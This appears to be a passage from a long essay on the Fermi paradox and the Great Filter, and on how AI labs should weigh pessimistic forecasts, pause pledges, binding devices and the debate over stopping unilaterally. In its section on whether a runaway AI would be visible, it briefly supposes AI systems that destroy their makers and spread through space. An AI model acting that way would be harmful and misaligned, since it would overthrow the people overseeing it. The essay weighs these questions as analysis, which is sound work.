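Unlike Death, a late filter doesn't adjust to what we do. In Damascus, fleeing fails because Death has foreseen it, so the choice to flee is itself a reason to reconsider. Turchin and Yampolskiy replace Death's foresight with typicality: if we are a typical civilisation, we will make the mistake that the others made. But if one technology killed everybody else, any civilisation that avoided it would be saved, however predictable its choice. A civilisation with good evidence that its strategy is rare and sound therefore has no such reason to change its mind once it has chosen.

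### Choosing at random

Tossing a coin in her head would not help the woman in Damascus, because Levinstein and Soares assume that Death can predict any such toss. If she had a coin that Death could not predict, she would have about an even chance of living.

Turchin and Yampolskiy propose something similar for humanity. If every reasonable strategy has killed the civilisations that chose it, we could use a quantum random number generator to choose which technologies to give up (such as nanotechnology, synthetic biology or high-energy physics), how fast to develop, and what kind of government to have. They would run it only once, so that nobody could repeat the draw until they liked the result. The whole world would have to abide by the result, and Turchin and Yampolskiy admit that we are far from being able to coordinate like that.

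On this argument, the chance of success is about 1/N, where N is the number of civilisations that reached our stage. If there were 100 and randomising saved one in ten, about ten would have survived and we would see them. Since we see none, the chance must be closer to one in a hundred. Seven yes-or-no choices, for example, can come out in 2⁷ = 128 ways, and if only one is safe, randomising succeeds one time in 128.

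The formula supports their estimate if every civilisation randomises. With N = 100, q = 1 and s = 0.01, the chance of a silent sky is 37 percent. But silence limits only the product qs. If one civilisation in ten randomised, a success rate of one in ten would be just as consistent with what we see. No observation sets a lower limit on s, so choosing technologies at random could be worse than useless.

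Turchin and Yampolskiy raise this problem. If civilisations reason alike, they may all randomise, and most may die because they abandoned something they needed, which would make randomising itself the filter. They propose a "meta-random" strategy, in which a civilisation first tosses a coin to decide whether to randomise. If the toss goes against randomising, it follows the plan it thinks best.

This would stop randomising from killing everyone, but it doesn't fit the evidence well. If 1,000 civilisations had used the rule, about 500 would have followed their best plan, and the silence would be overwhelming evidence that best plans don't work. Turchin and Yampolskiy call randomising a last resort, a "plan D" for when other plans have failed or are already in place.

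The programmer Vladimir Slepnev worked through a smaller version in the comments on Turchin's earlier post with the same title. In his example, you are the second student to take an exam whose only question is what fruit the examiner is thinking of. The first student was as clever as you and failed. He probably said "apple", so you should say something else rather than choose at random. After N failures, you should guess the next most likely fruit. Slepnev at first concluded that randomising never makes sense, but changed his mind about students who don't know whether they are first or second.

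Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the fruit is an apple, 30 percent that it is a pear and 20 percent that it is a cherry, and the second student sits the exam only if the first has failed. If both reason alike and say "apple", there is a 50 percent chance that one of them passes. If each tosses a coin to choose between apple and pear, the chance rises to 60 percent, because they sometimes give different answers. Civilisations that can't tell how many came before them are in the students' position. Turchin replied that they might do better still with an external counter, such as the age of the universe, which would let later civilisations choose strategies further down the list without tossing a coin.

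In the exam, the benefit is that somebody is more likely to pass. A civilisation that cares only about itself benefits only if others really have failed with the obvious answer, so it must again ask how sure it is that they have.

### A filter needs a cause

Stuart Armstrong, who studies existential risk, describes the Great Filter as an extreme outside view. If our models of the future predict a galaxy full of visible life, something in them is wrong, however reliable they seem. But in *The Great Filter isn't magic either*, he objects to treating the filter as a force that defeats every plan. If civilisations destroy themselves, they do so through specific causes that we can look for.

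He points out that the silence is evidence that some filter exists, but it does not favour a late filter over an early one, so other evidence has to decide between them. Nuclear war may well end our civilisation, but to explain the silence it would have to end about 99.999 percent of civilisations, and nothing we know suggests a rate that high. Even if we started out thinking a late filter was a million times more likely than an early one, evidence that halved those odds twenty times would make the two about equally likely.

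Armstrong also imagines two new papers on the risk of nuclear war, which had been estimated at 10 percent. One finds that earlier work overlooked important facts and lowers the estimate to 5 percent. The other has far better data and raises it to 20 percent. Despite the higher estimate, the second paper makes war less likely to be the filter, because better data leave less chance that the true figure is 99.99 percent. Someone who fears a late filter should therefore worry most about risks that nobody understands well. Armstrong includes biotechnology among these but not asteroids, whose dangers astronomers can estimate.

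He is right that the filter must work through actual causes, but his evidence is weaker than it first looks. As he says himself, the civilisations that destroyed themselves presumably also thought things were going well. A reassuring estimate, like a favourable review of a safety plan, is evidence of success only if it is less common among those that fail than among those that succeed.

An ordinary cause could also be strong enough if it kept operating. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models the risk of somebody using biotechnology to destroy civilisation, and gives humanity a median survival time of decades to centuries. If half of the remaining civilisations die in each such period, about one in 10²⁴ is left after 80 periods, which is few enough to leave the sky empty. With a median of a century, this would take 8,000 years. The result depends on nearly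 every civilisation developing biotechnology before it colonises other stars, and then living with the same danger for thousands of years without reducing it or moving away.

Some astronomers have suggested a social explanation, that civilisations either blow themselves up or grow too peaceful to colonise anything. Hanson similarly replies that this would have to happen very reliably, since a few exceptions would be enough to fill the sky, and that its proponents give no reason to expect such uniformity.

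### Whether a late filter is bad news

In *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News*, Wei Dai argues that nobody should be sorry to learn that the filter is late. He imagines a powerful being who will toss a coin and wipe out humanity if it lands heads. If you can have the toss now or in five years, you should choose the later one, since everybody gets five more years. Likewise, he would choose a late filter over an early one because a universe where the filter comes late contains more life, so he sees no reason to treat a late filter as bad news.

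Hanson answered in the comments that late filters are better from a god's point of view, but that people who already know they have survived every earlier step get bad news if they find that the biggest filter is still ahead. Another reader used the coin example to say that a late toss is better than an early one, but an early toss that has already come up tails is better still. Wei Dai then conceded that his claim might be wrong, because he wasn't sure why we call anything good or bad news.

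Hanson's answer seems right for anyone estimating a plan's chances. Wei Dai's point is about which universe to prefer, while Shulman's argument depends only on the probability that S will work in ours. Wei Dai agrees that work on late filters may be worthwhile, because more civilisations like ours exist where the filter is late.

Paul Almond, whose comment Turchin and Yampolskiy quote, suggested a way to make the silence less ominous. Humanity could adopt a policy of staying invisible to any civilisation that might have adopted the same policy. If others reason as we do, they are hiding too, which would explain the silence without anyone having failed. But we would be choosing the policy mainly for what it indicates, as the lab did when it picked plan Q, and hiding would not remove any existing danger.

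### Whether the filter is ahead at all

Hanson thinks most of the filter is probably in biology. He counts about nine hard biological steps, plus one for getting the right star and planet and one for not destroying ourselves soon. If each has a one percent chance, the chance of passing all eleven is 1 in 10²². Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter*, note that the observable universe has about 10²² stars, so this would be enough to make us the only civilisation in it.

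That calculation still gives humanity only a one percent chance of surviving, but its result depends very little on this last step. If we were certain to survive, the other ten steps would each need a chance of about 1 in 158 instead of 1 in 100 to give the same result, and nobody knows those chances well enough to tell the difference.

The history of life on Earth can't easily settle the matter, even though life appeared here quite early. Hanson explains why with the example of someone who has an hour to open five combination locks by trial and error. The locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases where all five open in time, the last two each take about 0.24 hours on average, although one is ten times harder than the other. We could study Earth's history only if every step succeeded in time, so a step that went quickly may still have been extremely unlikely.

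There may be no paradox to explain. Estimates of the number of civilisations come from multiplying several factors, some of them almost unknown. Anders Sandberg explains in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that if we replace single guesses with ranges that reflect our uncertainty, it is unsurprising to see no other civilisations, even when the average estimate is high. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the galaxy contains 10,000 civilisations and a 90 percent chance that it contains only ours. The average is over 1,000, but we are probably alone, in which case no late filter has destroyed other civilisations.

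Wilman and colleagues report that some critics reject the idea of a filter because the search for life has barely begun, and they answer that a colonisation explosion would be obvious by now. But they also allow that civilisations may level off in population and energy use and never expand. All of these doubts either reduce N or suggest that silence need not mean failure. Shulman's argument is only as strong as the case for a large N, and few people could claim the 92 percent confidence that the odd strategy needed.

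### A runaway AI would probably be visible

Even someone who believes in a late filter has reason to doubt that AI is that filter. An AI that destroyed its makers could still spread through space, and astronomers would see its activity much as they would see that of its makers. Armstrong, Turchin and Yampolskiy all conclude that AI is a poor candidate for the filter.

The astronomer Michael Garrett argued the opposite in 2024. He expects civilisations to build superintelligent AI before they settle other planets, and suggests that it could limit their lifetimes to 100 or 200 years, so that one or two civilisations in the galaxy would be communicating by radio at any time. Wilman and colleagues are less sure, because many researchers expect any aliens we find to be machines. Garrett's account holds only if, in practically every case, the AI also disappears or at least stays at home.

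Miller, in *When two existential risks are better than one*, treats a late filter and unfriendly AI as tending to exclude each other. If many civilisations had reached our stage and usually lost control of AI, we should see the results. Since we don't, good evidence that AI is dangerous is also evidence that few civilisations got this far, which suggests an early filter. Miller concludes that convincing evidence for both dangers should possibly make people more hopeful than convincing evidence for only one.

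With Felton, he also suggested that the silence should make us slightly more willing to try building a self-improving AI, because its failures would be visible and we see none. The silence may mean that few civilisations have tried this, in which case the discount on common strategies doesn't apply, but that doesn't make it safe. If AI usually expands whether or not its makers keep control, an empty sky is about equally likely whether AI safety plans tend to work or tend to fail. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so a lab should barely change its estimate for its own plan.

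## Committing to a plan one expects to fail or abandon

Whether a safety plan would work on a superhuman AI depends largely on facts that no lab controls, but a lab has at least some control over whether it keeps to its plan. A pessimist could still estimate her lab's chance of keeping a promise the way an outsider would, by looking up how often labs keep such promises. Some philosophers think this would be a mistake, because people settle what they will do by deciding, not by predicting.

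### Deciding and predicting

Marušić (2012), in *Belief and Difficult Action*, describes a smoker who decides to quit and throws away his cigarettes. He has read that most people who quit needed several attempts, often as many as eight to ten, and he knows of nothing that sets him apart from them. His doctor should doubt that he will succeed. If he shares her doubt, his decision isn't serious, and if he doesn't, he believes something against his evidence. Promises raise the same problem. Someone who promises to do something asserts that she will do it, so Marušić thinks she is sincere only if she believes it. By this standard, a lab is insincere if it promises to stop training at a danger threshold but privately expects to continue.

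The lab could promise only to try. Marušić rejects this in an interview with Marshall, *evidence agency and bad faith*, where he asks how it would sound to tell the person you love, "I promise to try to be faithful to you." Promising to try makes sense when something outside your control, such as a late train, might stop you, but only your own choices can stop you from being faithful.

Marušić develops his solution in *Evidence and Agency* (2015). He argues that if an action is up to us, we may settle whether we will do it by weighing the reasons for doing it. If those reasons are good enough, we can rationally believe that we will do it, even when the evidence suggests a significant chance that we won't. This conflicts with *evidentialism*, the view that a belief should follow the evidence, whoever the belief is about.

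Marušić explains the difference with a marathon that allots its places by lottery. You have an 80 percent chance of getting a place, and runners like you who get one have an 80 percent chance of finishing. A forecaster multiplies the two and gives you a 64 percent chance of finishing the race. He thinks you should treat only the lottery as a matter of chance, because you can't decide to run on condition that you run. He says it would be stupid to ignore the second figure, because it indicates how difficult the race will be, and so whether it is worth the effort and how hard to train.

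Vavova defends a similar view in *Deliberation and prediction*. She accepts that people can bet on their own conduct as a bookmaker would, but thinks it is a mistake for people deciding what to do to treat their own giving up like losing a lottery. Failure rates still help them decide how to proceed. A smoker who ignores these rates may try to quit during a stressful month with nobody to help him.

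Marušić's argument applies to a lab only to the extent that the lab's conduct is up to the people deciding. He counts an action as up to us if we will succeed as long as we keep trying. Stopping a training run seems to meet this test, since a lab needs no scientific breakthrough to switch off its computers. But by the time the lab reaches the threshold, the leaders who promised to stop may have left, or investors may have replaced them. Those leaders have to predict what their successors will do, because they can decide only their own actions.

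### How much bad news a committed person should absorb

Morton and Paul (2019), in *Grit*, doubt that Marušić's view covers many difficult goals. A student starting a doctorate doesn't know whether continued effort will be enough, so she can't assume that finishing is up to her. Morton and Paul think she should count setbacks as evidence about her chances. But they also think someone who gives up whenever another option looks more promising will rarely achieve anything that takes years.

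They propose that committing to a goal should raise a person's *evidential threshold*, the amount of evidence she needs before changing her mind about whether she will succeed. A student choosing between physics and English can reasonably drop English after one disastrous grade. Once she has chosen physics, a single bad exam should not convince her that she can't do it. She should still use the result to change how she studies, and keep it in mind in case there are more. If enough bad results follow, she should lower her confidence sharply.

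This assumes that reasonable people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Morton and Paul think they often can when a goal is distant and the evidence is mixed. They would first rule out ways of responding to evidence that are bad at reaching the truth, then choose among the rest on practical and ethical grounds. The higher threshold doesn't apply to evidence a person already had. If an adult has tried many times to run a mile in under ten minutes and never managed it, committing to a career as a world-class runner doesn't make it reasonable to expect one. Similarly, adopting a plan doesn't entitle a lab to discount compelling evidence it already had against that plan.

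*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) objects that the account neglects the person's freedom and does not easily reconcile her reasoning before committing with her reasoning afterwards. For example, a failed safety test that would have stopped a lab from choosing a plan might not be enough to make the lab drop the plan a day after choosing it.

In most of Morton and Paul's examples, the person who persists also pays for failing. A novelist who never finds a publisher loses years she could have spent on something else. A simple calculation shows how much it matters who else pays. If success brings a gain G and failure a loss L, both compared with quitting, then persisting is worthwhile when the chance of success is above

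L / (G + L)

Suppose the novelist would gain 10 if she succeeds and lose 2 if she fails. She should continue as long as her chance of success is above 2/12, or 17 percent. If other people would also lose 40 when she fails, she should continue only if her chance is above 42/52, or 81 percent. These are thresholds for acting, whereas Morton and Paul's is for changing a belief. Still, a lab that is slow to change its beliefs will also be slow to notice that its chance of success has fallen below 81 percent.

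Their account allows for this. They argue that people for whom failure would be catastrophic may need to stay highly sensitive to bad news even after committing. A low-income student who fails a course could lose his funding and have to leave college, so he may be right to drop it at a point where a richer student should carry on. By the same reasoning, a lab should respond to even weak evidence that its safeguards are failing. But a researcher who spends ten years on an unpopular idea about alignment mostly risks her own time, so she can reasonably show more grit than a company deciding whether to continue a dangerous training run.

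Quitting can also hurt others if less careful labs take over. This makes L smaller, because quitting wouldn't have prevented all the harm. But a lab that thinks it is more careful than its rivals will easily believe that less careful labs would take over. Morton and Paul point out that an impartial observer has no need to guard against premature despair, and so no reason to adopt the higher threshold. This is an argument for letting someone outside the project judge when the evidence is bad enough that a lab should stop.

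### Whether anyone can forecast her own choice

A more radical objection is that someone deciding between options should not assign any probability to choosing each one. In 1977 the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued that such probabilities have no role in a decision, because you choose the act you like best regardless of how likely you are to choose it.

Levi's *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) adds an argument about betting. Suppose a lab's director prefers stopping a training run to continuing it, and someone offers her a bet that pays $100 if she stops. She should be willing to pay any price below $100, since she can stop and collect. If her fair price for a bet measures how likely she thinks the outcome is, she must be certain that she will stop. But then continuing is no longer a real possibility for her, and she has nothing left to decide. Levi thinks probabilities for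 one's own options are useless for deliberation, though he doesn't call it incoherent to have them.

Rabinowicz (2002) examines both arguments in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*. In a passage that Levi quotes, Rabinowicz replies that someone who doubts she will go through with an act may be wary of betting on it. Levi answers that the act in his example is fully under her control, so she has no room for this doubt.

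Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the assumption that betting prices measure belief. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if someone offered him a million dollars to do so, he would lie awake worrying. A bet on your own choice likewise changes what you are betting on. He also denies that a rational person must be certain of choosing rationally. People have evidence about their choices, including what they did in similar situations, and this evidence can change while they deliberate. If you are choosing between two universities and one raises its offer by $10,000, you become more likely to accept that offer, even before you decide.

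Hájek finds the ban on predicting one's own choices especially implausible for groups. The ban appeals partly because people feel they can't see themselves as agents and as objects of prediction at the same time. A company has no such feeling, and one department can forecast the board's decision while the board is still discussing it.

A lab can forecast whether it will keep its promise even if Levi is right, because he allows people to assign probabilities to acts they aren't deliberating about or don't control. When the lab writes its safety plan, it is deciding what to promise. The decision whether to stop at the threshold comes later, and other people may make it. Once the lab reaches the threshold, the board has to make that decision. A forecast that it will probably break the promise is then no reason to break it, although the causes behind the forecast, such as a competitor's progress,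 may be.

### Professor Procrastinate

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter asked in 1986 what someone should promise if he can foresee that he won't follow through. Chung (2019), in *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate*, retells their story of a professor who is invited to review a book. He is the best person to review it, and the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and nobody would review the book, which is the worst outcome. If he declines, someone less suitable will review it.

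According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), the case goes back to a 1978 paper by Holly Smith. In the encyclopedia's version, a graduate student needs comments on a paper before a job talk. Good comments from the professor would get the student a first-rate job, and mediocre comments from someone else would get the student a second-rate one. If the professor agrees to comment but doesn't, the student gets no job.

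*Possibilists* hold that the professor should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. He could write the comments despite his laziness. *Actualists* hold that he should decline, because his choice should depend on what would actually happen if he accepted.

Jackson and Pargetter were actualists. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes them as saying that we should evaluate options "in terms of what agents would do were they to adopt them". Which options to compare depends on the question. Declining is better than accepting if the question is whether to accept, but accepting and writing is best if the question is which complete course of action to take.

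The professor therefore ought to decline, and also ought to accept and write the review, which looks like a contradiction. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their answer that he ought to decline only because he wouldn't write the review if he accepted. If he did accept and write it, that reason for declining would no longer hold, and he would have done everything he ought to do.

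Actualism has the uncomfortable result that the professor's laziness gets him out of some work. A weak-willed lab gets no such benefit if the alternative to promising to stop later is to stop now, because it then has to give up more than a lab that can trust itself.

### The promise to stop at a threshold

Suppose a lab is considering two plans. Under the first, it builds increasingly capable models up to a danger threshold and then stops. This gives a 70 percent chance of safety if the lab keeps its promise to stop, and 20 percent if it doesn't. Under the second, it stops earlier, at a point where stopping is easy, which gives a 50 percent chance. These figures are invented. If k is the probability that the lab keeps its promise, the first plan's chance of safety is

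70% × k + 20% × (1 − k)

This is higher than 50 percent only if k is above 60 percent. A possibilist would recommend the promise whatever k is, because the lab could keep it and 70 is more than 50. An actualist who doesn't know what the lab would do needs an estimate of k. The table shows how the break-even point moves if one of the other assumptions changes.

| Change to the example | How often the lab must keep its promise |
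|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Stopping early gives a 60% chance of safety | 80% |
| Breaking the promise still gives a 35% chance | 43% |
| The lab sticks to an early stop only 90% of the time, and otherwise has a 20% chance | 54% |

The last row matters because an early stop is also a commitment. A lab that stopped training this year could start again next year. If it would abandon an early stop as readily as a later one, stopping early does not protect it from its own weakness.

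The record of pause pledges suggests that k is well below 60 percent. With a uniform prior, the four weakened or dropped pledges give the next one a 17 to 33 percent chance of surviving, depending on how independent they were. Raising that estimate to 60 percent would take two kept pledges if the four count as a single case, or seven if they were independent. No lab broke any of the four pledges at the moment of danger, so the record is only indirect evidence of what a lab would do then.

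An average can also hide when a lab is likely to give in. Suppose a lab would keep its promise 90 percent of the time with a comfortable lead and 30 percent of the time with a rival close behind, and that the two situations are equally likely. The average is 60 percent, at which promising and stopping early each give a 50 percent chance of safety. But the promise gives a 65 percent chance with a comfortable lead and only 35 percent with a rival close behind. If the lab can find out which situation it will face while it can still stop early, it should promise if it will have a comfortable lead and stop early otherwise, which raises its overall chance of safety to 57.5 percent.

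### Binding devices

A lab can arrange things in advance so that it is more likely to keep its promise, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In the example, each 10-point increase in k raises the chance of safety by 5 points. An arrangement that raised k from 40 to 70 percent would therefore raise the chance of safety from 40 to 55 percent and make the promise the better plan.

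The simplest way to make a commitment harder to abandon is to announce it publicly. Marušić mentions a story that Charles de Gaulle announced on television that he was giving up smoking, which would have made it embarrassing to start again. AI companies also published their pause pledges, but embarrassment was not enough to preserve them. A company that can rewrite its own policy can remove a promise when it issues a new version.

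A financial penalty is stronger if it is large enough. Suppose a lab cares only about money, and continuing past the threshold is worth between zero and $10 billion to it, with every amount equally likely. It will stop if the penalty is larger than the gain. A $1 billion penalty makes it stop 10 percent of the time, and a $6 billion penalty makes it stop 60 percent of the time. Whoever is owed the money must also want to collect it, so the lab can't owe it to its own investors.

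Other devices take the decision away from the people most tempted to continue. A lab could give an outside body the power to halt a training run, or support a law that requires a halt. An agreement with competitors instead weakens the reason for breaking the promise. If rivals had kept such an agreement, it would have removed much of Anthropic's worry about less careful developers setting the pace, which a penalty would not have done.

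Binding devices have drawbacks, since a lab that can't change its mind can't correct a badly chosen threshold. For example, a rule that stopped training whenever a model passed a quick test of biological knowledge might stop it for no good reason. If a device lowered the chance of safety by 4 points through mistakes like this, it would have to raise k by more than 8 points to be worthwhile. A lab can't make this comparison without forecasting its own conduct, which is a practical reason to predict its follow-through while it is still choosing a plan.

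### Whether confidence helps

If confidence made people more likely to succeed, a pessimist might have a reason to be more confident than her evidence supports. Morton and Paul review research showing that people who score highly on grit are more likely to get through the gruelling first summer at West Point, the US military academy, and do better in the National Spelling Bee. A later meta-analysis questioned how large the effect of grit is. The studies they review also have a limitation, since they measured perseverance, which people can have without rating their chances highly.

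Men usually do better than women on tests of spatial reasoning, but in an experiment by Zachary Estes and Sydney Felker, the difference practically disappeared when everyone had to answer every question. Morton and Paul take this as evidence that confidence affects results partly by influencing how easily people give up. If so, a lab could get much of the benefit of confidence by requiring its researchers to finish the planned experiments, whatever they think of their chances.

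Confidence can also do harm. Morton and Paul think a public speaker needs mostly confidence, but that more goals depend on effort, practice and sacrifice, which an overconfident person is less likely to see as necessary. They cite an account of Princeton students who persisted with organic chemistry after advisers suggested dropping it, and who often got low grades that endangered their chances of getting into medical school.

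A lab that expects to keep its promise to stop may be more likely to keep it, because it may save money for the pause and avoid contracts that depend on the next model. Believing that a model is safe has no similar effect on its safety. Suppose k, the probability that the lab keeps its promise, is 30 percent plus 0.4 times the probability that its leaders assign to keeping it. If they say 50 percent, k is 50 percent and they are right, but the early stop is the better plan. If they are certain, k rises to 70 percent, which gives a 55 percent chance of safety and makes the promise the better plan.

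The leaders would then do better by believing something the evidence doesn't support. Morton and Paul accept that a self-fulfilling belief can be justified, because it is true if you hold it. But certainty that the lab will keep its promise isn't self-fulfilling here, since the lab would still break it 30 percent of the time. Leaders who were certain would also see no need for a binding device. They can get the benefit without the false belief, because saving the money and avoiding the contracts would raise k whatever they believed.

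Another possibility is to keep two estimates of the plan's chance of success, an honest one for forecasting and a more hopeful one for making decisions. Morton and Paul compare this with someone who doubts that a ladder is sound but climbs it as if it were. They think it makes more sense to act as if the ladder might break, even when you believe it is sound, if a fall would be serious. For a lab, that means preparing for its safeguards to fail, and for its own leaders to break their promise, even if it expects neither.

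## What a lab or researcher should do with a pessimistic forecast

A plan that raises the chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe from 10 to 12 percent will probably fail, but it may still be the best plan available. Out of 1,000 worlds like ours, 100 would avoid catastrophe without the plan and 120 would with it. The other 880 end badly either way, so a pessimist should decide based on the 20 worlds the plan saves rather than on its failure rate.

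### The difference a plan makes

An accurate base rate may not change which plan a lab should choose. Suppose a lab gives its current plan a 20 percent chance of success and an alternative 24 percent, then learns that plans of both kinds succeed half as often as predicted. The estimates fall to 10 and 12 percent, but the alternative is still better. The correction matters if one plan deserves a larger discount than the other, or if the alternative has a downside that doesn't shrink with its benefits. For example, if adopting the alternative would also speed up the race and so add 3 percentage points to the risk, the lab should adopt it if its advantage is 4 points but not if it is 2.

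To estimate the difference, a planner has to know what would happen otherwise, and that varies from one choice to another.

| Choice | What to compare it with | What the answer mostly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Join a frontier lab | The person the lab would hire instead | How differently the two would act |
| Stay at one | Leaving to work elsewhere or speak publicly | Whether staff can change the lab's decisions |
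| Race for the lead | Staying slightly behind the leaders | Whether the lab would spend its lead on safety |
| Slow down | Keeping pace | Whether rivals slow down too |
| Stop | Carrying on with the present plan | Who takes the lab's place |
| Back a treaty | Putting the same effort into safeguards | The chance of agreement and how much it would help |

A treaty looks hopeless if you ask only whether it will happen. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, lists the usual objections to a proposed international slowdown, starting with the claims that America would never agree and that China wouldn't either. The United States' 1946 offer to place atomic weapons under international control is also a discouraging precedent, since it failed within a year.

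But suppose a treaty would raise the chance of a good outcome from 10 to 60 percent. A campaign that raised the chance of a treaty from zero to 5 percent would add 2.5 percentage points, more than the plan that adds 2. A campaign that raised it only from 5 to 6 percent would add half a point. So a supporter has to estimate how much her own effort changes the chance of a treaty, which is harder than looking up how often treaties fail.

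### Building it because others will

People who join a race they expect to end badly often argue that somebody will build the technology anyway, so it had better be somebody careful. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* summarises how Max Tegmark, a physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, describes this "safer hands" argument. In his account, its supporters think superintelligence is inevitable because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, and so want their own company or country to build it first.

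Amodei's version relies less on inevitability than on his view that the danger depends on developers' choices, which he writes in his November essay matter enormously when many groups can build powerful AI. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* reconstructs the beliefs that would make Anthropic's strategy attractive, including that aligning a superintelligence is probably not that hard and that totalitarian governments or rogue groups are fairly likely to misuse AI, with terrible results. Staying at the frontier then gives the company a say in government decisions. Someone who thinks alignment will take decades could accept everything Amodei says about careful developers and still conclude that none of them is careful enough.

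An invented example shows what the argument has to establish. A careful lab that enters the race has a one in five chance of building the first dangerous system, and the risk of catastrophe is 10 points lower if it does. If its rivals behave exactly as they would have anyway, its entry cuts the risk by 2 points. But each further lab that enters makes the race tighter and adds 3 points. Let d be the difference between the chance of one more entrant if the careful lab enters and the chance if it stays out. Then

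change in risk = −2 + 3d

This is zero when d is 2/3, so entry breaks even if it comes with a rise of about 67 percentage points in the chance of one more entrant, for instance from 10 to 77 percent. That is a large rise for a single rival, but if five others are considering entry, a rise of about 13 points for each has the same effect.

### When rivals reason alike

A new lab's entry could cause such a rise, because the lab trains people who later start their own companies and its success attracts investors to the field. Effects like these matter under both causal and evidential decision theory.

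The rise could also come from a *correlated choice*, one that people who reason alike are likely to make whether or not they influence each other. Founders in different cities may read the same essays, each conclude that they would be more careful than the rest, and each start a lab. A founder's own decision is then evidence about what the others will decide, which counts under EDT but not under CDT. The table shows the change in risk, in percentage points, for several versions of the example.

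| Why one more entrant becomes more likely | Change under CDT | Change under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | −2 | −2 |
| Entry causes an 80-point rise | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Rivals reason alike, giving an 80-point rise | −2 | +0.4 |
| Entry causes 50 points, and reasoning alike adds 30 | −0.5 | +0.4 |

In the third case, functional decision theory agrees with EDT if the rivals are running the same reasoning, and with CDT if they tend to reach the same conclusion for different reasons.

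Much of the effect has probably been causal. OpenAI's founders were partly reacting to Google, and both Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence have founders who came from OpenAI. A lab that can see which rivals have already entered also learns nothing more about them from its own decision. So the disagreement between the theories matters mostly for choices that rivals haven't made yet, such as whether to pause.

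The same arithmetic applies in reverse to a pause. Suppose a leading lab adds 2 points to the risk by pausing alone, because less careful rivals catch up, and each rival that also pauses removes 3 points. If no rival would have paused otherwise, the pause is worthwhile only if there is more than a two-thirds chance that one will follow. In the autumn of 2026, people argued publicly and at length about how likely that is and what to do if nobody follows.

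### The argument about stopping alone

In "Against SURA", the writer Scott Alexander argues against the view that safety-minded companies and countries should stop building advanced AI even if their competitors carry on, and that safety-minded employees should resign. He calls this view SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the post before disputing it. Alexander wants a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but doubts it will happen. He calls everything else Plan C and expects a large share of humanity's successes to come from it. He objects that SURA sacrifices Plan C for Plan A, and thinks it hurts even Plan A's chances.

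The damage to Plan C could matter even if SURA did make a pause more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a global pause has a 10 percent chance of happening, and that a good outcome has an 80 percent chance with a pause and a 30 percent chance without one. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 8 + 27 = 35 percent, and more than three-quarters of it comes from worlds with no pause. Now suppose a campaign for stopping raises the chance of a pause to 15 percent but drives careful people out of the labs. If the chance of a good outcome without a pause falls to 25 percent as a result, the total falls to 33 percent. If it falls only to 28 percent, the total rises to 36 percent, so whether the campaign helps depends on a difference of a few percentage points that nobody can measure.

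Mowshowitz agrees that Plan C matters and calls this Alexander's strongest argument. But he thinks reasonable calls to stop probably also help Plan C on balance, though he isn't sure. He also thinks the world as a whole should prepare for both, which doesn't mean each person or group has to.

In Alexander's preferred form of Plan C, the careful companies build a lead, then pause together just before AI becomes really dangerous and work on safety until their rivals have nearly caught up. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, gives an economic argument for this. Monitoring and delays are expensive, so only a company with a lead and some market power can afford them. If the leaders stop now, the companies behind them will catch up and everyone will take bigger risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, so waiting to pause seems less dangerous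 to him than to Alexander's critics. The company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.

The plan requires a lead long enough for the alignment research. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) attributes a similar plan to Anthropic, in which the company races to the most capable AI it can control and then uses its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month, which is little time for research that Lifland expects to take years. CA23 grants that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices, that commercial success gives it influence over policy, and that few other groups have laid out a plan this fully.

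Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher, thinks Alexander picked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a company stop its frontier training runs, move the staff to alignment and product work, and start training again if its pause doesn't lead others to pause. In the earlier example, suppose that resuming after no one follows adds only half a point to the risk, instead of 2 points, and that a pause with one follower still lowers the risk by 1 point. The pause is then worthwhile if the chance of a follower is above one in three, which is half the chance a permanent pause needed.

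Irving thinks a mutual promise to pause if the others do is no easier for companies than a unilateral pause. He argues that they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about one another's intentions, which companies rarely do. A company pausing on its own can define the pause to suit its teams.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the racing itself. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) applies a moral rule he learned from Alexander's older essays, which is to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Alexander had praised logical debate as a weapon that works better for people who are right, unlike violence, which works equally well for anyone. People on every side can be sure they are the good side and try to build powerful AI first for that reason.

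Buterin's rule resembles the EDT calculation, but it depends on what would happen if everybody acted this way, not on how likely they are to do so. In the example about entry, suppose four labs each decide that they are the careful one, and one of them is right. That lab lowers the risk by 2 points and the other three raise it by 3 points each, so together they raise it by 7. But if a lab's rivals would race whatever it did, it could lower the risk by racing, even though racing fails Buterin's test. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that he does put cooperation first. His first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that they may fail to agree.

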